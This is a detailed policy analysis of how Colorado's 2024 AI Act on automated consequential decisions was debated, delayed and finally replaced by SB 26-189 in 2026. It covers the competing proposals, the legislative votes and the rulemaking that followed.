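The draft would have removed the requirement that deployers report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days. The business groups wrote only that it "may be legally problematic" to make a company report itself. They presumably worried that a report would become evidence against the company in other lawsuits. But the act already waived any duty that would violate an evidentiary privilege, and regulators commonly require reports of harmful failures.

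The draft appears to have kept developers' duty to warn deployers but ended their duty to tell the attorney general. It would also have let a developer investigate and confirm a customer's report before the 90 days began. This is sensible because a customer may be mistaken, but the draft set no deadline for finishing the investigation.

The enacted law let the attorney general request a developer's documentation, or a deployer's risk policy and impact assessments, without suspecting a violation. The draft would also have required "reasonable cause" to believe the company had violated the law, and would have let companies ask for 45 days beyond the 90 they already had to respond. CTA's panelist compared this to traditional law enforcement, which investigates misconduct after the fact, and said it would let the office concentrate on cases where it had grounds for concern. Polis, Weiser and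 Rodriguez had endorsed much the same approach in their June letter.

Together, these limits leave the attorney general with few ways to find a reason to investigate, though each looks moderate on its own. Companies would not report discrimination, the office could not check their records for it, and consumers would learn less about how software had been used to evaluate them. Bias in software is rarely obvious, since each applicant sees only her own rejection.

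Task force members liked the detail of the proposals but worried about transparency. A member from the Center for Democracy & Technology said the business groups' exemptions from disclosure and self-reporting came from the EU's AI Act. Another doubted that the existing duties would cost much, because most companies would use AI to do the paperwork. AI may well make drafting an assessment cheaper, but somebody still has to test the system and take responsibility for the answers.

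The business groups also wanted to stop the attorney general from adding requirements to the act through rules. Under the enacted text, a company had to follow both the statute and those rules to earn the presumption of reasonable care. The groups argued that open-ended power to add duties would conflict with Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power legislators can give officials. The attorney general's office had not yet written any rules. Weiser planned to do so after legislators finished amending the act, according to Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025).

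The public interest groups counted rulemaking among the act's strengths because it let the attorney general clarify the law. Companies that complained of vague terms also stood to benefit. The draft would still have allowed rules that explained existing duties, but it's often hard to tell whether a rule explains a duty or adds to it. If the act requires an analysis of discrimination risks and a rule requires a particular statistical test, a company could argue that the rule does either.

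### What a rejected applicant would receive

Suppose the Denver company's software misreads a woman's résumé and records that she lacks a required certificate. It ranks her near the bottom, and no recruiter reads her application.

| | Enacted act | Joint industry draft |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice of the AI system, its purpose, a plain description and a contact | The same |
| With the rejection | The main reasons, how and how far AI contributed, and the type and source of the data | A statement that AI was a substantial factor, and which system it was |
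| If the data is wrong | A chance to correct it | None |
| If she objects | An appeal to the company, with human review where technically feasible | A chance to report her concerns to the attorney general |

Under the enacted act, an applicant whose certificate was misread could find the mistake, correct it and ask a person to review the decision, but under the draft she would learn only the name of the software. She could write to the attorney general, but the office would have little reason to act because misreading a certificate is not discrimination, and the draft gave it no power to reconsider her application. In their note on this clause, the business groups mention only the appeal, but their redrafted list also appears to drop the explanation and the chance to correct data.

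The journalist Sealover reported in *Business leaders plead for changes in state's new AI law* that developers and deployers called the appeal process "untenable". If 400 people applied for one job, nearly all of them could appeal, and a recruiter might have to read the applications that the company had bought the software to avoid reading. The small business exemption did not cover appeals, so changing the appeal process was one of the proposals most likely to save work for the small deployers whom Saunders' seat represented.

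Another reason, according to CTA's panelist, is that isolated appeals may not provide enough evidence of discrimination. Under the draft, the attorney general would have to set up procedures for receiving consumers' concerns and use those concerns in deciding whom to investigate. A hundred reports about the same software could reveal a pattern that no single applicant or employer would notice. This is a good argument for collecting reports, but not for making consumers give up the appeal in exchange, because the state could look for patterns while companies corrected individual mistakes.

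The public interest groups wanted to give the applicant more information than the act as passed did. Before the decision, the company would have to tell her which characteristics the software measured, how it measured them and why they mattered to the job, and give her a link to the results of the latest impact assessment. The groups said developers routinely gave this kind of information to prospective customers. It would be especially useful to disabled applicants, who may need to ask for a different test before the software scores them.

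They wanted explanations that people could act on after a rejection, as in Minnesota's privacy law, which lets consumers ask what they could have done to get a different result. They argued that a company should not use a system if it could not explain the system's decisions in that way. They also criticized the act for letting a company refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", since the consumer was better placed to judge that.

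## The February 2025 report and what became of the proposals

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force finished its report in February 2025. The report sorted the changes that various groups wanted by how close those groups were to agreeing. It offered no wording for amendments and recommended that the groups and legislators keep talking.

### How the task force sorted the proposals

The report sorts proposed changes into four categories. The first, "apparent consensus", covers minor changes that legislators should adopt unless someone raises a strong new objection. The second covers changes where everyone accepted that a concern was valid but disagreed about the details, which more time might settle. The third, harder category covers changes that one side might accept only as part of a wider bargain over several sections of the law. The fourth covers firm disagreements, on which the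 task force made no substantive recommendations.

The report lists subjects, not individual proposals. The table places each main proposal in the joint industry draft under the subject it belongs to.

| Industry proposal | Category in the report |
|---|---|
| Narrow the list of consequential decisions | Achievable with more time |
| Exclude more systems and businesses | Achievable with more time |
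| Reduce the documents developers owe deployers | Achievable with more time |
| Require no more than one impact assessment a year | Achievable with more time |
| Tie "algorithmic discrimination" to existing law | Depends on other changes |
| Count only modifications that increase a known risk | Depends on other changes |
| End self-reporting to the attorney general | Depends on other changes |
| Give credit for following outside risk standards | Depends on other changes |
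| Weaken the duty of care | Firm disagreement |
| Add a 90-day right to cure | Firm disagreement |
| Replace the consumer's appeal with a report to the attorney general | Firm disagreement |
| Protect "confidential or proprietary" information as well as trade secrets | Firm disagreement |
| Stop the attorney general from adding duties by rule | Firm disagreement |
| Substantial factor (no new wording offered) | Firm disagreement |
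| Small business exemption (no new wording offered) | Firm disagreement |

The table lists nothing under apparent consensus because the report gives no examples. The task force mentions "a handful" of minor changes but never names them, so a legislator who wanted to start with the easy changes could not have identified them from the report.

The business groups had made little progress on their top priorities. Champoux had presented three "Key Proposals" in December, and the report placed two of them, the right to cure and the change to appeals, under firm disagreement. The third, disclosure to the attorney general, depended partly on what companies would have to tell consumers directly.

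The task force also left open whether to keep the law's duty of care or replace it with something stricter or weaker. Neither side liked the duty as enacted, so dropping it was a possible compromise, but the two sides wanted very different replacements.

The report attributes no position to any member. It refers only to "industry groups" and "public interest groups", so it cannot show what Saunders argued or whether she supported every item in the joint industry draft.

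The Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025), an earlier draft dated January 30, listed trade secrets, the attorney general's rulemaking and the law's start date among the issues where agreement was achievable. The final report moved all three to the list of firm disagreements, which grew from five items to seven.

The last meeting, on January 31, probably explains the change on trade secrets. According to Byte Back, leading members said then that they did not expect consensus on trade secrets or disclosure. Public interest advocates had responded to industry's fears about competitors by saying the disclosures were meant to show compliance, not to release secrets. Byte Back's account does not explain the change on timing, which soon became the main subject of the dispute.

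### SB 25-318

On April 28, 2025, Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025). Titone sponsored it in the House. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) included much of what the business groups had asked for and sometimes went further. It tied algorithmic discrimination to existing law, ended self-reporting to the attorney general, and removed the duty of care.

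The bill would have required deployers to assess each system before first using it and then once a year. Because this fixed schedule made the definition of "intentional and substantial modification" unnecessary, the bill deleted it, as the task force had suggested might happen.

The bill kept appeals but narrowed them. A consumer could appeal only a decision based on incorrect data or on unlawful information or inferences, and could not appeal if someone else had already taken the last opening. The applicant in the earlier example, whose certificate the software misread, could not have appealed once the Denver company had filled the job.

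The bill would have eased the requirements for small companies. It would have raised the threshold for the deployer exemption from 50 employees to 500, then lowered it in stages to 100 by April 2029. It would also have given some start-ups relief from developers' disclosure duties if they had limited revenue and investment and their customers used their systems for no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year. That limit would have fallen to 2,500 before the relief ended in 2030. The limit on decisions partly addressed Titone's argument that impact matters more than company size.

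Public interest groups also gained from the proposals. Impact assessments would have covered a system's validity, barriers for disabled or pregnant people, and possible violations of labor and privacy law. Consumers would have learned which personal traits a system evaluated, how it evaluated them, and why they mattered to the decision. A company that could not give accurate explanations would not have been allowed to use the system.

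But the bill required risk programs, impact assessments, corrections and appeals only for systems that made decisions without meaningful human involvement. The public interest groups had warned against this kind of narrowing in December.

The bill tightened the existing defense instead of adding the right to cure that the business groups wanted. To use the defense, a company had to fix a violation within seven days of finding it and show that the violation was inadvertent, did not result from negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers.

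Saunders testified against the bill on behalf of CTA on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists three other CTA witnesses who opposed it, including Nordmark. Barko of TechNet testified in favor of amending it, so two of the partners in the joint industry draft took different positions. Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO was neutral. The committee then voted 5 to 2 to postpone the bill indefinitely, on Rodriguez's own motion.

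The summary does not give Saunders' reasons. Rodriguez had also handed out a complete replacement text that morning, so it is unclear which version she was opposing. In IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*, the privacy lawyer David Stauss attributed the bill's failure more broadly to a split between developers and deployers over which of them should be responsible for what happens with a model once it is on the market. That disagreement would have been awkward for CTA, since its members included both.

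### The campaign for delay

On the day the bill died, Polis and other officials published a letter arguing that "more time is needed" to make the 2024 act workable, the National Law Review reported. Supporters of a delay tried again before the session ended, but Titone stopped them with a filibuster, according to Simon in *Colorado's AI Act*. The act's start date remained February 1, 2026.

CTA kept pressing for a later date. Saunders said the association wanted to extend it "to at least 2027" to leave enough time to address its "serious concerns with the law". Titone replied that the tech industry was more interested in getting rid of the law altogether. Both statements appear in *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado’s AI law as Congress weighs ban*, a Denver7 story by Richard that Rocky Mountain Voice republished.

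Saunders' statement asked for a delay, not repeal, but CTA had just opposed a bill containing several changes it had sought. Some small developers viewed the bill more favorably. Kelly Kinnebrow, a Boulder psychologist who had built an AI platform and testified against the 2024 act, told Denver7 that the bill had clearer exemptions for a start-up the size of hers. CTA may have had good reasons to oppose other parts of the bill, but Kinnebrow's view shows that it offered something to the kind of company Saunders represented on the task force.

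### The August special session

Polis called a special session in August 2025, mainly to repair the state budget, and also put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez introduced SB 25B-004, which would have replaced the 2024 act with a law based largely on disclosure. More than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the bill, according to an Axios analysis that Simon cites.

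At the first hearing, on August 21, Saunders testified on behalf of CTA in favor of amending the bill. TechNet and the Colorado Chamber took the same position, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025). Twenty-six witnesses supported the bill, including Gedye, Robinson and Forseth, who had served with Saunders on the task force.

The talks broke down over liability. The bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, which generally means that an injured person can collect the full damages from either company, and that company can then seek a share from the other. A software firm might have had to pay for discrimination that was mostly its customer's fault. But the rule would have spared a rejected applicant a long argument between the two companies about which one caused the harm.

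Simon reports that the bill at first protected companies from this liability in some circumstances, and that Rodriguez removed those protections during debate. Rodriguez later tried to withdraw the liability clause itself, but it was too late.

On Sunday, August 24, legislators thought they had the outline of a deal. It would have simplified disclosure, let consumers correct their data and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, according to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law*. The deal had fallen apart by Monday morning. Rodriguez told the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together but that "big tech" disliked the liability, The Colorado Sun reported.

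Furman gave a different account in the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *Colorado Chamber Statement on AI Legislation*. She wrote that the Chamber and CTA had negotiated in good faith, but that "certain groups" wanted a liability system that would raise legal risks for all businesses. Her statement suggests that opposition went beyond the largest technology companies, but it does not show who withdrew from the Sunday deal or what part Saunders played.

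Rodriguez then narrowed his bill to a delay. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved the act's start date to June 30, 2026, and left its duties unchanged. The bill passed the Senate 29 to 3 and the House 48 to 14. Titone removed her name from it in protest.

In a written statement, Saunders welcomed the delay as a chance "to work collaboratively on practical solutions". CTA had asked for a delay until 2027 and got one of almost five months. Simon argued that this was no victory for industry, because the law itself was unchanged. That was a fair reading in 2025, but the law did not survive the next session.

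In September, CTA and the Colorado Chamber defended the pause in a Colorado Politics article, *From pause to possibility*, calling it an opportunity to build on existing progress "rather than starting over". In a March 2026 sequel, *From pause to progress*, Morris Saunders and Furman wrote that state leaders had done what they asked by pausing and bringing more people into the discussion.

### The 2026 working group

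By then, Polis had convened a new group, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group, on the Colorado Chamber's recommendation. It included business and consumer representatives and met partly in private. In March 2026 it unanimously adopted a framework for replacing the 2024 act, but nearly every participant also asked for "targeted revisions", according to Coltrain and Klamann in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations*.

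Saunders said in a statement that CTA had voted yes with changes in mind, but the article does not report which changes CTA wanted. She looked forward to seeing the group's progress in legislation. Adam Burrows of the investment firm Range Ventures was one of the few who voted for the framework as it stood.

Rodriguez introduced the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on May 1. It closely followed the group's draft except on the right to cure, according to Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado’s Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor* (2026). Rodriguez cut the cure period from 90 days to 60 and gave the right an end date. He still complained that his bill had "no testing, no requirements". Polis signed it on May 14, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026).

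### What the new law did with the December proposals

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removed the duty of care and the requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments. This made many of the old arguments moot, including those over proposals to weaken the duty, require assessments less often or give credit for following outside standards.

The new law also drops the small business exemption. That exemption had mainly spared small deployers from programs and assessments that are no longer required, but the new law gives them no special relief from its requirements for notices, corrections or human review.

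The new law also drops the term "algorithmic discrimination". A developer or deployer can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, which is close to what the business groups wanted when they tried to tie the definition to those laws. Courts must apportion fault between developers and deployers, and the law creates no new joint and several liability. It also voids contracts that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other. Industry largely got what it wanted on the issue that had caused the August deal to fail.

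Several proposals from December 2024 survive more directly:

- **Self-reporting.** Companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general.
- **Scope.** Legal services are off the list of covered decisions, and the definition of a developer extends only to businesses whose systems or components are for consequential decisions.
- **Records.** Deployers must keep records for three years after a decision, not three years after they stop using the system.
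- **Right to cure.** Companies get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the right expires in 2030.

The cure provision is a concession to industry, but its limits address some of the strongest objections to the 90-day version, because a company that repeatedly ignores the law cannot count on a warning each time.

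Legislators rejected the proposal to replace the consumer's appeal with a complaint to the attorney general. After an adverse decision, a consumer can ask to have inaccurate personal data corrected and can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and must not simply defer to the software. However, a deployer has to offer the review only where it is "commercially reasonable", and a deployer with 400 applicants may argue that it is not.

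They also declined to protect all "confidential or proprietary" information. The main disclosure rules protect trade secrets and information that other laws already shield, although a looser clause covers health-care organizations' decisions about financial assistance. Creditors did not get the business-wide exemption they wanted, so the furniture chain with its own payment plan would still have to follow the law when it used AI to hire. A federal credit notice can satisfy the state's notice rules for the same lending decision if it contains what Colorado requires.

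"Materially influence" replaced "substantial factor" as the test. An output must now be more than a minor factor and must actually affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. It is no longer enough that the output could change the result. The new test is somewhat narrower, but it is not the "controlling factor" test that the public interest groups feared.

Whether the Denver company's software is covered is much clearer under the new law than it would have been under the joint industry draft. The law excludes tools that only organize information for a human reviewer, but not tools whose rankings materially influence the decision, so the company could not avoid the law by calling its applicant rankings preparatory.

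### The rules and the xAI lawsuit

The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that start date on November 20, 2026. Weiser must adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by the law's start date. According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, he published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26, where technology, banking and other business groups objected to the short time for compliance.

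Weiser's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) replied that this promise does not bind future enforcement and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. He also argued that parts of the draft go beyond the statute, much as the Colorado business groups had feared in 2024. EPIC and two allied groups made the opposite complaint, that some draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility.

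Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 act in federal court in Colorado on April 9, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), and the U.S. Department of Justice joined the challenge. Weiser agreed that month to suspend enforcement. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports that he later confirmed he would not enforce the act over the summer.

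That promise mattered because SB 26-189 repeals the old text only on January 1, 2027. Read literally, the bill left the 2024 act's duties to begin on June 30, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's statement that those duties never took effect is right in practice, since only Weiser could enforce them, but it is harder to reconcile with the statute's wording. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the suit as continuing in October, though the text it challenges is due to be repealed in January.
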